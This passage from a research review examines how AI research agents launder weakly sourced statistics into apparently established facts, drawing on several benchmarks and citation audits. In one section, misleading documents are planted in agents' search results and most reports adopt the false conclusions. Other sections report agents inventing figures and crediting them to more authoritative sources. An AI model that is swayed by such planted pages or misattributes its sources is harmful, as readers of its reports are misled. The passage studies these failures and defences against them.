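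A model could score well on these scenarios by doubting everything, so 96 of them have a matched control that makes the same claim but supports it with at least two independent primary records. For the bronze, these were a laboratory's measurement and an entry in a certified registry. Another version keeps the weak origin but adds an editor's note to one of the other pages, warning that the figure is unverified and comes from a single unsupported source.

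Each model had instructions to describe how well established the answer was and to be accurate about the strength of the evidence. GPT-4.1-mini, acting as judge, then sorted the answers by whether they presented the claim as established, hedged, traced it to a weak origin or did not commit to it. Only answers that presented the claim as established count as laundering. GPT-4.1-mini laundered 74 of the 100 claims when it took the test itself, but a judge only has to recognise how an answer is worded. Five human annotators checked a sample, and their majority verdict on whether the answer presented the claim as established matched the judge's in all 72 cases that both had labelled.

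The first two columns of figures below give the results of the main test. The last two come from a follow-up experiment, described in the next part.

| Model | Weak-origin claims accepted | Matched controls accepted | Follow-up: one shared origin | Follow-up: two origins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
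| Qwen2.5-32B | 70% | 100% | 72% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B | 53% | 97% | 76% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| o3 | 5% | 100% | 12% | 71% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 100% | 68% | 75% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% | 4% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 79% | 53% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 92% | 0% | 50% |

GPT-4o-mini accepted nearly all the claims, well sourced or not. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 accepted none of the weak-origin claims but more than 90 per cent of the controls, so general caution can't explain their results. Sonnet looks more cautious than it is because it withheld approval in 13 of the 96 controls over placeholder page addresses ending in ".example". Under a plainer prompt, it accepted 94 of the 96.

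When explicitly warned that a figure had a single weak origin, none of the twelve models laundered more than 4 per cent of the claims, so all of them could act on that information. Without the warning, seven often failed to work out that the figure had a single weak origin, or to act on it.

Making GPT-4o-mini reason step by step before answering did little to help, as it still laundered 89 per cent of the claims. Among OpenAI's cheaper reasoning models, o4-mini laundered 32 per cent and gpt-5-mini laundered none.

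### What the careful models were reacting to

The weak-origin scenarios differ from their controls in two ways. All their pages depend on one source, and that source often sounds unreliable. A model could pass by noticing that a blogger admits to guessing, without following any citations.

Jiao and colleagues used a rewiring probe to distinguish between the two explanations. They wrote 100 pairs of scenarios in which every page had the same neutral style, like an entry in a registry. The two scenarios in each pair differed only in two citation links, which determined whether the pages all traced back to one origin or to two independent ones. A model that follows citations should accept the claim more often when there are two origins.

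GPT-5.5 did so decisively, accepting 4 per cent of the single-origin bundles and 93 per cent of those with two origins. The reasoning model o3 and Claude Opus also responded strongly, though Opus was strict enough to reject half of the bundles with two origins. No other model in the main group changed its answer by more than 11 percentage points in the right direction. (Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Jiao and colleagues tested separately, went from 18 to 99 per cent.)

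Haiku and Sonnet had near-perfect scores in the main test, yet Haiku accepted 68 per cent of the claims that rested on one origin and Sonnet accepted 53 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 98 per cent, up from 29 per cent in the main test. When the origin's wording was not suspicious, these models mostly took the figure as established, so their restraint in the main test must have come from the origin's description of itself.

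A second version of the probe supports this reading. Jiao and colleagues replaced the pages at the end of the citation links with personal notes whose author calls the figure a guess with no measurement behind it. No model, not even GPT-4o-mini, then accepted more than 4 per cent of the claims, whether there was one origin or two. In the main test, by contrast, the admission is often loosely worded and on only one page, alongside four confident ones, and some origins contain no admission.

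In threat reports, the original source of a bad statistic seldom looks unreliable. Nothing in the wording of the 80 per cent ransomware paper suggested a guess, and a vendor's survey has a sample, a chart and a press release. A model that discounts a page only when it is worded like a guess will treat such a source as reliable, and will then count the pages that cite it as further support.

Some models could identify the shared origin when asked and still disregarded it in their answers. GPT-4.1 correctly named and counted the origin in 91 of the 100 single-origin bundles, but presented the claim as established in 89. In a separate test on 30 scenarios, Jiao and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the complete list of which page cited which, and it still laundered 22 of the claims. (It laundered none when they gave it a verdict on the sourcing as well, which is the basis of a remedy discussed later.)

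GPT-4o-mini also rarely recognized when a claim had no primary source. Asked to count the independent primary sources in 30 weak-origin bundles, it gave the correct answer, zero, in only three. It treated the anonymous origin as a primary source in 14 cases and one of the echoes as a primary source in the other 13. When Jiao and colleagues replaced one echo with a genuine primary record, the model correctly counted one source in 25 of 30 cases.

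Among the six models that laundered most, 79 per cent of the laundered answers referred to agreement among sources, in phrases such as "multiple sources" or "consistently across". The share ranged from 58 per cent for Qwen3-30B to 99 per cent for GPT-4o. Most of the other answers called the claim "widely documented" or used a similarly vague phrase. Jiao and colleagues sorted the answers by keywords, which is crude, and a model's stated reason may not be why it gave the answer. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, asked Llama 3.1 70B which document, if removed, would change its answer most, and it picked the right one for 26 per cent of questions. References to agreement are therefore better evidence of how laundered claims look to a reader than of how the model arrived at them.

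### When the origin is missing

An agent may never see the original source of a claim. In a pilot with 30 scenarios, Jiao and colleagues varied which pages carried an uncertainty label. When every page carried the label, neither GPT-4o-mini nor Haiku laundered any claims. When only the original source carried it and the model could read that source, GPT-4o-mini laundered 2 of the 30 claims and Haiku none. When the search results left out the original source and contained only pages that repeated the claim confidently, GPT-4o-mini laundered 23 and Haiku 5.

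A hospital group's agent is in this last position if it finds the press article and the statistics round-up about Harrow Mail but not the survey. The model has seen no weak text, so it could detect the problem only by reading the citations carefully.

Jiao and colleagues then let an agent do its own searching. They connected gpt-researcher, an open-source research agent, to a simulated search engine and ran it twice on each of 30 scenarios, once with the origin unavailable and once with it available. The agent never retrieved the origin, even when it was available. With GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model, all 60 reports presented the claim as established. With Haiku, four reports did so when the origin was unavailable and none when it was available. Every report mentioned the origin by name, since it appeared in the other pages' reference lines, so the GPT-4o-mini reports presented the claim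 as established even though they named its weak source.

To check that invented facts had not caused the problem, Jiao and colleagues also collected twenty documented cases of circular reporting or copying, including Alan MacMasters, the supposed inventor of the electric toaster, and the release year of the Casio F-91W watch. For the ten cases in the second of two batches, archived pages show that somebody added an unsourced claim to Wikipedia and other websites later repeated it. In six of those ten, the Wikipedia article eventually cited websites that had repeated its claim. One claim originally had a "citation needed" tag, which the websites repeating it left out.

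| Pages shown | GPT-4o-mini accepted | Claude Opus accepted |
|---|---|---|
| First ten cases, echoes only | 5 | 0 |
| First ten cases, with a page exposing the error | 0 | 0 |
| Second ten cases, echoes only | 7 | 1 |
| Second ten cases, with a page exposing the error | 1 | 0 |
| Second ten cases, with the original unsourced Wikipedia text | 7 | 0 |

The last row shows that seeing the origin did not help GPT-4o-mini at all, because it treated the unsourced Wikipedia text as one more source that agreed. The low scores for Opus are harder to interpret because these errors are famous, and in three of the second ten cases Opus recalled the correction without prompting. It would have no correction to recall for a vendor survey that nobody had yet examined.

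Neither the 20 hand-picked cases nor the invented scenarios can show how often agents launder claims on the open web. The exact percentages also depend on which model wrote the scenarios. GPT-4o-mini laundered claims in 11 of the 30 scenarios written by o3 and 14 of the 30 written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 96 per cent of those written by Opus. The division between careful and careless models was more consistent. GPT-5.5, o3 and the three Claude models laundered claims in none of the new scenarios, while every other commercial model did so in at least five scenarios in each set.

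Jiao and colleagues' scenarios were easier than the web in one respect, because every page stated which other pages it cited. Many statistics round-ups don't link to anything, and a trade news article may credit "researchers" without naming them, so an agent would first have to work out who copied whom. GPT-5.5 followed the citations well in these scenarios, but it might do much worse without them.

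### Copies, paraphrases and different outlets

If models don't follow citations, something else must make five pages more convincing than one. Other experiments have separately varied the number of pages, their wording and their publishers' names.

For the GroupQA dataset, Naphade collected 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and 15,058 web documents that argued for one answer or the other. In one experiment, Naphade recorded each model's answers to 200 questions without any documents, then added up to ten documents that opposed each answer. These were either different documents or paraphrases of a single document.

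All four models reversed their answers more often when given paraphrases (70 to 76.5 per cent of cases) than when given different documents (63 to 68 per cent). For Llama 3.1 70B, though, different documents had more effect when there were only one or two, and paraphrases overtook them as the number grew.

New arguments from new documents did no more to change the models' answers than the same argument in other words. That doesn't prove that models favor repetition itself. By Naphade's own grading, three-quarters of the web documents were weak, so ten paraphrases of one clear page may have competed with ten pages that barely supported their claims. The models also weren't given publishers' names or dates.

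Disagreement between the documents reduced the effect. When Naphade started with one document on each side, the models changed their answers less often, and Llama gave relatively more weight to different documents than to paraphrases, though some smaller models still favoured the paraphrases. Naphade therefore suggests retrieving opposing views on purpose, but for a threat statistic there may be none to retrieve. The 80 per cent ransomware paper, for example, circulated for months before its best-known critics responded.

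*How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) found that adding different documents improved the accuracy of models' answers by 7 to 25 percentage points more than adding duplicates, and by 8 to 21 more than adding paraphrases. This is compatible with GroupQA's results because a paraphrase can persuade a model without giving it new information. In GroupQA, Naphade measured how often a model changed its answer, not whether the new answer was right.

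Metales and colleagues varied the outlets as well as the wording. They showed four models reports from invented publishers containing 80 false claims about invented people, and asked whether each claim was true. The table gives the share of false claims each model accepted.

| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
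| Three identical copies from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three identical copies from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| The same, with a note that they share one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| Three different wordings from three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| The same, with a note that they are rewrites of one story | 57% | 99% | 97% | 36% |

Each model has its own weakness. Llama ignored claims repeated three times by one outlet but believed most of them when three outlets carried them. The larger phi4 responded to both repetition and the number of outlets. Gemini 2.5 Flash believed almost any single report, so repetition could add little. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model to reject every claim once a note explained that the copies shared a source. But when the three reports used different words, it accepted every claim, and it still accepted 36 per cent when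 a note called the reports rewrites of one story.

The models did not always accept a claim more often when they saw more copies of it. With ten identical reports, Llama's acceptance rate fell back to 44 per cent and phi4's to 50. In every condition, the models accepted true claims about invented people almost exactly as often as false ones, so repetition raised their confidence without making them better at telling the two apart.

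Exact copies may be easier for agents to discount than paraphrases. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), most models give word-for-word repetitions much less weight than they would if they simply added up the evidence, which suggests that they can detect some kinds of dependence. But repetitions of a threat statistic rarely match word for word. A journalist, a blogger and a compiler each rewrite the sentence, which removes the most obvious sign that they are repeating one another.

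Even the way an agent divides its evidence into records can change the result. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, gave four small open models the same 160 words of evidence in the same order, either as one record or as four. Splitting a single document into four records increased its influence on the choice between two prepared answers by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging four separate documents into one record, the opposite mistake, reduced their influence by 9 to 32 points.

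A research agent makes such divisions all the time. In Câmara and colleagues' system, three pages that repeat the Harrow Mail survey would reach the next model as three separate items.

*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that models generally prefer more credible sources, but that repeating a claim from a less credible source can reverse this preference. Changing the prompt did not correct this sufficiently, but additional training did. An agent that finds one cautious estimate from a statistics office and six blogs with a vendor's figure could therefore choose the vendor's figure.

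### Newer models, when somebody tells them who copied whom

Jiao and colleagues collected their answers from commercial models between late June and late July 2026, and AI companies have since released stronger models. Shao and colleagues tested four of the newer models that autumn on a more abstract task. Each model read six reports, three from each of two sources, about a claim that was either true or false, and estimated the probability that it was true. The prompt stated how reliable the reports were, which ones shared a source and how closely their errors were related, so the correct probability could be calculated exactly.

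Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave correlated reports almost exactly the right weight. At a correlation of 0.3, where three agreeing reports are worth 1.702 independent ones, they weighted them at 1.700 and 1.702. Claude Haiku 5.5, without extended reasoning, gave three exact copies the weight of about 2.9 reports, nearly as if they were independent. GPT-6 Luna, also without reasoning, mostly stayed close to its starting probability.

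The best current models can therefore do the arithmetic at the start of this section, and harder versions of it. But Shao and colleagues gave them the facts about dependence, which an agent on the open web has to discover for itself.

In the same experiment, Shao and colleagues tried a simple fix by adding an instruction to count only the earliest report from each source. Haiku's estimates improved when the reports from a source were copies, but got worse when the reports shared a source label and had independent errors. In the second case, Opus and Sol also gave worse estimates, because they followed the instruction faithfully and discarded good evidence. If a security company publishes separate measurements in 2024, 2025 and 2026, its three reports share a source label but may each contain new data.

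Better reading can't solve every case either. As Liu and colleagues point out, if two different histories of copying could have produced exactly the same text, no method that uses only the text can determine which one happened. Two articles that each contain the figure "61% of companies" might have taken it from one survey or, by coincidence, from two. An agent needs evidence from outside those sentences to work out which.

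### How database researchers detected copying

Database researchers faced this problem long before language models could write reports. When websites disagree about a fact, going with the majority fails if many of the sites copy from one another. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) proposed a way to detect the copiers from the data alone.

In one example, five sources list the employers of five computer scientists. The first source is right about all five people. The third is wrong about three of them, and the fourth and fifth have copied from it, adding an error or two. A majority vote gets those three people wrong, with three votes for the wrong employer and one or two for the right one.

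The copiers give themselves away through their shared mistakes. There is only one right answer to each question but many wrong ones, so two careful sources will often agree on the right answer and seldom on the same wrong one. Let *ε* be the chance that a source makes an error, *n* the number of possible wrong answers and *c* the share of its entries that a copier copies. The chance that two sources give the same wrong answer is

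*ε*²/*n* if they are independent, and

*cε* + (1 − *c*)*ε*²/*n* if one copies from the other.

With the values that Dong and colleagues used for their test on real data (*ε* = 0.2, *n* = 100 and *c* = 0.8), the probability that two sources share a particular mistake is 0.0004 if they are independent and about 0.16 if one copies the other. One shared mistake therefore multiplies the odds of copying by about 400. For a shared correct answer, the probabilities are 0.64 and 0.768, so the odds rise by a factor of only 1.2. Simkin and Roychowdhury's study of misprints also used shared errors as evidence of copying.

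A program needs the right answers to recognise shared mistakes, but a vote on those answers isn't reliable until the program has identified who copied. Dong and colleagues solved this with a program that estimates the right answers, uses them to estimate who copied from whom, reduces the copiers' votes, and repeats these steps until the results settle. A copier keeps part of its vote because it may have contributed some entries of its own.

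They tested this on author listings from 877 online bookstores for 1,263 computer science books, and checked the results for 100 of the books against their covers. A simple majority vote was right for 71 per cent of those books. Allowing for copying raised this to 83 per cent, also allowing for differences in accuracy between bookstores raised it to 87 per cent, and adjusting for similar spellings raised it to 89 per cent. The ten bookstores that others copied most were not especially reliable, and a vote among those ten alone was right for only 58 per cent.

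In one of their simulations, a program that estimated each source's accuracy but ignored copying did worse than a plain majority vote. Because the copiers agreed with one another, the program rated them as accurate and gave them still more weight. An agent that learns which websites to trust could make the same mistake.

The method suits bookstores better than threat statistics. Two bookstores may have hundreds of titles in common, and Dong and colleagues compared only pairs that shared at least ten. Two threat reports may share a single figure, and there is nothing like a book cover to check it against. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) adds that the method fails when sites copy from a good source, because they then have no mistakes in common. The method is more promising for statistics round-ups, which each list dozens of figures. Two round-ups that share the same misquotations have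 very probably copied from each other or from a third.

Partial copying is harder to detect than full copying. In another simulation, Dong and colleagues tested false sources against 25 honest ones. When the false sources copied everything from one another, even 1,000 of them could not overturn any correct answers, because the program detected the copying. When each copied only half of its entries and made up the rest, six were enough to overturn a correct answer. A compiler who takes half a list of statistics from one website and the other half from elsewhere would also look independent.

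## At which other steps does a figure lose its source or gain certainty?

LaunderBench gave models a fixed set of pages. A working research agent has to find pages, take notes on them and turn the notes into a report. A figure can lose its source or its caveats at any of these steps. Researchers have measured most of the steps separately, usually with questions unrelated to cyberattacks.

### Which pages the search returns

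In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) studied why AI search tools cite one page rather than another. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity commercial questions every day for 90 days and collected 468,037 citations. They compared pages within the same website to keep famous websites from distorting the results.

Relevance mattered most among the features of a page's content. A page received 15.5 per cent more citations if its best paragraph matched one of the questions one standard deviation more closely than average. Naming an author, which might signal credibility, made no clear difference. Pages with a named author received 14.9 per cent more citations in comparisons across websites, but apparently because heavily cited websites are more likely to name their authors.

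Together, all these features explained 2.8 per cent of the variation in how often ChatGPT cited a website's pages, while the results of its searches explained 32 per cent. ChatGPT rewrites each question into new search queries, and it cited only pages that those searches returned.

A statistics round-up is well suited to such a search. The line "61% of companies suspect that they have received an AI-written phishing email" closely matches a query about how common AI-written phishing is, while Harrow Mail's own report might begin with several paragraphs about its filters. Pages with links from more websites also received more citations, especially from Gemini, and round-ups attract links. (Chen and Koudas counted the links after collecting the citations, so they can't tell which came first.)

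AI search tools differ in how much they favour companies' own pages. On questions about US home internet, 64 per cent of ChatGPT's citations led to internet providers' websites, compared with 17 per cent of Gemini's. This qualifies the earlier finding from Koudas's group that AI search tools prefer independent publications. Chen and Koudas used small, cheap models, so the products most people use may behave differently.

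The mix of sources also changes with the topic and language. For English-language questions about mental health, *Sources of Truth* (2026) found that government sites and commercial health sites each received 22.6 per cent of citations, and news media only 0.7 per cent. In Chinese-language AI search, according to *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026), news media received 28.8 per cent, company websites 12.9 per cent and government sites 4.5 per cent. How well a page's content fit the question strongly predicted whether these search engines cited it, while a commercial score for website quality was only a weak predictor. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), government sites received a third of the citations that went to the 25 websites AI search tools cited most.

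Such lists of leading websites leave out most of what the tools cite. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) classified news, government and academic sites and the 200 most-cited websites, but 60.1 per cent of citations remained unclassified. Most citations of statistics round-ups are probably among them. No published count seems to cover questions about cyberattacks or to count press releases separately, so nobody knows what share of the sources for AI-written threat reports comes from vendors.

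### Noticing a weak source and still relying on it

An agent could make up for a poor selection of pages by giving weak ones less weight. This is hardest with sources of middling quality, such as vendors' blogs and the trade press. *The Synthetic Web* (2026), which tests agents on small artificial versions of the internet, excluded websites of medium credibility from its main experiments because models in pilot runs struggled to tell them from good and bad ones.

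A model can recognise the more reliable source and still give it little extra weight. In *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), three Qwen models could almost always tell which of two sources had the more reliable record, but swapping the records changed their final choices by at most four percentage points. Some other models recognised the better source equally well, and it influenced their choices much more.

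Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested models with statistics that could not be genuine. In one scenario, an analyst in a workplace chat reports a customer retention rate from a sample of 2,400, with a 95 per cent confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide. For a rate of 75 per cent, the interval should be about

2 × 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) ≈ 3.5 percentage points

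wide, or nearly 60 times as wide. When Pradhan and Goley asked six models to review the claim by itself, every model identified this flaw at least 95 per cent of the time.

They then showed the models the whole chat, in which three other sources disagreed with the analyst, and asked for a single estimate. They measured the analyst's influence as

influence = (*e* − *c*) / (*a* − *c*)

where *e* is the model's estimate, *a* is the analyst's figure and *c* is the average of the other figures. A model that ignores the analyst scores 0, and one that adopts the analyst's figure scores 1. In one case the analyst claimed 49 per cent and the others averaged about 82. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the analyst's interval suspicious, but still settled on an estimate of 52 to 55 per cent, which is an influence of more than 0.8.

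Across all six models and three subjects, adding impossible statistics to a source increased its influence about 74 per cent as much as adding valid ones did. This is partly because the models failed to detect some flaws, and they rarely detected the one in the marketing scenario even when they reviewed it alone. But the retention example shows that a model may be able to check a number without the check affecting its answer. Precise figures such as the "80.83 per cent" in the ransomware paper could gain influence in the same way.

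Pradhan and Goley also gave the models a checklist of the exact flaws to look for. They describe the result as blanket scepticism, since models that trusted the impossible statistics less also trusted the valid ones less. That description seems too harsh for some models. The checklist cut the influence of impossible statistics on GPT-5.4 by 0.22 and of valid ones by only 0.04, but it barely reduced the influence of impossible ones on Claude Haiku 4.5.

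### Links that work and claims that fail

Once an agent has chosen its pages, it has to attach them to the right claims. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write cited reports from a set of 130 research questions. They checked whether each link opened, whether the page covered the claim's topic, and whether it contained the claim's facts. These are the results for five of the models.

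| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For all 11 commercial models, more than 94 per cent of links worked and more than 80 per cent of pages were relevant, but the scores for whether the page supported the claim, in the last column, ranged from 39 to 77 per cent. A reader who clicks on a citation will therefore usually find a page about the right subject, but often won't find the claim on it.

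The last column measures citation support, though Onweller and colleagues call it "factual accuracy". When a passage ended with a citation, their software applied it to all the uncited sentences before it. A model would lose marks for the earlier sentences if the citation supported only the last sentence, so the scores may be somewhat too low.

More searching lowered the models' support scores. Onweller and colleagues let two models make between 2 and 150 tool calls, such as searches, before they wrote. GPT-5.4's support score fell from 79 to 17 per cent, with more than half of the drop between 2 and 10 calls, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80 to 58 per cent. The scores for links and relevance stayed above 92 per cent throughout. Onweller and colleagues attribute the drop to information overload. This is plausible, but an agent that has read more may also make more specific claims, which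 are harder to support.

The abstract describes this as a drop of "approximately 42%", and that figure could easily be laundered too. It is the average of a 62-point fall and a 22-point fall, so it means 42 percentage points. The average relative fall was about 53 per cent. Somebody who repeats "accuracy falls by 42% when agents search more" would also omit that only two models were tested and that their results were very different.

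An earlier audit, *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), found similar problems in public AI search and research tools. It split each answer into single statements and compared the sources cited for each statement with the sources that actually supported it. Between 40 and 80 per cent of citations were accurate, depending on the tool. Some tools also listed sources that their answers never cited, which makes an answer look better researched than it is.

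*DeepTRACE* also reports that 97.5 per cent of the statements from Perplexity's research tool had no support in any listed source. This is hard to reconcile with the first result, because if at least 40 per cent of the tool's citations were accurate, nearly all of those would have to belong to the remaining 2.5 per cent of statements. A language model judged whether each source supported each statement, and its verdicts agreed only moderately with those of human annotators (a correlation of 0.62).

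Broken and invented links are a smaller problem and easier to fix. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested ten mostly older models and found that 5 to 18 per cent of the web addresses they cited did not open. Between 3 and 13 per cent had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a web archive, and so probably never existed. Giving three models a link-checking tool cut the share of dead links to below 1 per cent.

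### Notes that pass from agent to agent

Most research systems, including Câmara and colleagues', divide the work among several agents, which can lose a citation at each handover. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) looked for the agents responsible in three open-source systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. In these systems, a searcher excerpts or summarises web pages, researchers write notes from the results, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. MS-Agent also has a reporter that drafts the chapters.

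Hirsch and colleagues compared each sampled sentence with the material received by the agent that wrote it. They counted a mistake if the sentence added something unsupported, relied on uncited material, dropped all its citations, or kept some but not those that supported it. The table gives the share of sentences (or excerpts) with a mistake.

| Agent | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
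| Searcher, word-for-word excerpts | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Searcher, summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter | – | 61.6% | – |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Agents did well when they excerpted or summarised one page at a time. AI-Q's searcher did badly at summaries because, unlike the other two, it merges several pages into one answer. Model quality also matters. AI-Q's researcher runs on a small open model and its orchestrator on GPT-5.2, while every agent in TrajectoryKit runs on the small gpt-oss-20b. Hirsch and colleagues did not swap the models, so they can't separate the effect of a weak model from that of a hard task.

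A researcher agent in AI-Q wrote that infrastructure made up about 6 to 7 per cent of the assets of large pension investors, "according to the OECD 2023 Annual Survey". It had taken the figures from other documents, and the OECD report it cited did not support them. The orchestrator then copied both the figures and the citation into the final report. Its sentence matched the researcher's note, but credited the figures to a more authoritative source than the one they came from. In TrajectoryKit, the orchestrator itself repeatedly invented a precise statistic and cited a real page for it.

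Hirsch and colleagues traced the errors in finished reports backwards from the last agent to find where they began. They attributed 84.7 per cent of AI-Q's errors to the orchestrator, even though its researcher made mistakes more than twice as often. About 31 per cent of the errors in AI-Q's reports were unsupported claims, and the rest were faulty or missing citations. The method is biased towards attributing errors to the orchestrator, because it stops at the first faulty agent it reaches. If the researcher garbles a figure and the orchestrator then drops the citation, the method attributes the error only to the orchestrator.

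Because excerpts had a low error rate, Hirsch and colleagues gave AI-Q's orchestrator the original excerpts instead of the researcher's notes, and the share of claims with adequate citations rose from 64.5 to 69.7 per cent. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information raised the share by about as much. Both gains are only slightly larger than the scores' standard error of three to four points, so they are encouraging but not conclusive. The study also left out tables, which are likely to contain many of a threat report's numbers.

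### Wording that is stronger than the source

A writer can cite the right page and still overstate what it contains. Wang and colleagues built ForceBench to test for this error. Each of its 198 items has a passage, a claim that the passage supports and a slightly stronger claim that it does not. In one item, the passage gives a range of 1.5 to 2.0 for the number of people an Ebola patient typically infects, and the stronger claim gives only 2.0.

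Wang and colleagues distinguish five ways to strengthen a claim. The Harrow Mail figure went through three of them: its scope widened, an old result was presented as current, and a possibility was presented as fact. The other two are presenting an association as a cause and presenting a range or an approximate number as exact.

ForceBench tests the models that grade citations, so it doesn't measure how often research agents overstate their sources. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored how well a passage supported each of two claims, one weaker than the other. With ordinary instructions, they failed to give the weaker claim the higher score in 47.2 per cent of cases. A crude program that counted the words shared by claim and passage failed in only 32.8 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours the program, because ties count as failures and the models were more likely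 to tie, having only full, partial and no support to choose from. When Wang and colleagues told the models to consider how strong a claim the passage justified, failures fell to 24.5 per cent. The models were better at noticing a change from association to cause than changes in numbers, dates or certainty, which matter most for a threat statistic.

Onweller, Venkit, Hirsch and their colleagues all used language models as graders in the audits described above, and those graders may have passed some claims that were stronger than the cited page supported.

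### What one misleading document can do

The studies so far examine one step at a time. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) follows false claims through whole research projects. The researchers chose a false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks and had a language model write documents supporting it. Five models with search tools then checked every document, and the researchers kept only those that all five identified as misleading.

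The researchers added these misleading documents to the search results of two open-source research agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each tested with three language models. No report adopted the false conclusion when the search results contained no misleading document, but 54.7 per cent did when they contained one. A report counted as adopting the conclusion only if it endorsed it, not if it merely mentioned or rebutted it.

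Adding more documents made little difference. Adoption peaked at 61 per cent with three and was 58.3 per cent with five. Repetition did influence models in other experiments, but here one document was already enough in most cases, much as Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly any single report in Metales and colleagues' test. Zhu and colleagues recorded only whether a report adopted the conclusion, so extra copies could still have made its wording more confident. Adoption by Google's Gemini Deep Research did rise with repetition, from 27 per cent with one document to 54 per cent with three.

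The timing of the documents mattered far more. Adoption was 40.5 per cent when the agent received them before starting its research, 44.2 per cent when it found them partway through, and 85.5 per cent when they arrived just before it wrote the final report. These tests used three documents by default, so 85.5 per cent is not the effect of a single late page. Presumably, an agent that receives documents late does less of the further searching that might contradict them. A hospital group's agent that looks for one more number to complete its introduction would be in a similar position.

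A document's appearance also influenced the agents. Documents that looked like academic papers succeeded in 61 per cent of cases, blog posts in 53, news articles in 44 and social media posts in 37.5. Attributing a document to a more prestigious institution also helped, but by less. The 80 per cent ransomware figure had both advantages, since it came from a working paper with MIT's name on it. A document's position in the search results hardly mattered.

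Zhu and colleagues tried two defences in DeerFlow. The first was an instruction telling the agent to treat information as unverified until it had found primary or independent sources. The second was another agent that checked the finished report claim by claim. Without a defence, adoption was between 60 and 76 per cent, depending on the model. The instruction reduced this to between 37 and 57 per cent, and the checking agent reduced it to between 20 and 58 per cent. Using both worked best for two of the models, but for the weakest model it was slightly worse than either defence alone. The checking agent searched the same contaminated collection, so it could find the misleading documents again and take them as support.

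These percentages don't predict how often agents go wrong on the open web, because each document addressed its task directly and argued for a definite conclusion, whereas a typical bad statistic is one line on a long page. But models on the open web may still build a report on a document that they can recognise as misleading when asked. People can also plant misleading pages, and an agent that accepts an honest mistake will often accept a planted falsehood.

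### Two cases from threat intelligence

Practitioners have run into the same problems with threat reports. In *Can AI Do Intelligence Analysis?*, the security blogger Dimyanoglu (June 2026) describes a weekend project to build a team of AI analysts that would automate structured analytical techniques, the slow group exercises that intelligence analysts use to guard against bias. Six agents passed their work down a line, and the final report named hacking groups that appeared nowhere in the evidence they had collected. One project can't show how common this is, but Hirsch and colleagues found the same fault in almost every agent that combines several sources. A model can also easily supply the name of a well-known group from memory, and a reader would probably find it plausible.

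The other case, described in G DATA's *LLMs in Security Research* (September 2026), concerns an article that nobody could check. Somebody sent the German antivirus company a suspicious file that its products did not detect, together with a link to an article analysing the malware. G DATA's analysts found that the file was harmless. They couldn't tell whether the article was wrong or was about a different file, because it did not include a hash that they could compare with the file they had received. The article did identify some browser extensions, but by then their identifiers led to different files.

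The analysts suspected that an AI had written the article but could not prove it. G DATA rightly treats the question as secondary, because even a careful human article would be impossible to check without the hash. Readers need the hash to connect the claim to the file that was examined, just as they need the sample size and questionnaire to check a survey. News sites also pick up such write-ups and lend them credibility, and G DATA warns that "being quoted by others" is different from independent corroboration.

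### Why a laundered figure can pass every audit

Suppose the hospital group's agent finds the statistics round-up and a second one that copied it, then repeats their sentence about the 61 per cent figure word for word and cites both pages. The audits would treat this case as follows.

| Audit | What it checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Onweller and colleagues | The link opens, and the page is relevant and contains the claim | Both citations pass all three checks |
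| Venkit and colleagues | The cited sources support the statement | Both citations are accurate |
| Hirsch and colleagues | Each agent's text follows from its material and keeps the right citations | No agent is at fault |
| Wang and colleagues | The claim is no stronger than the cited passage | The wording is acceptable |

None of them would discover Harrow Mail's 212 customers. Hirsch and colleagues trace errors further back than the others, but they stop at the web page the system retrieved and assume it is sound. Wang and colleagues deliberately leave out the authority of the source and how several sources combine. These limits are sensible for a test of citation support, which is worth measuring in its own right.

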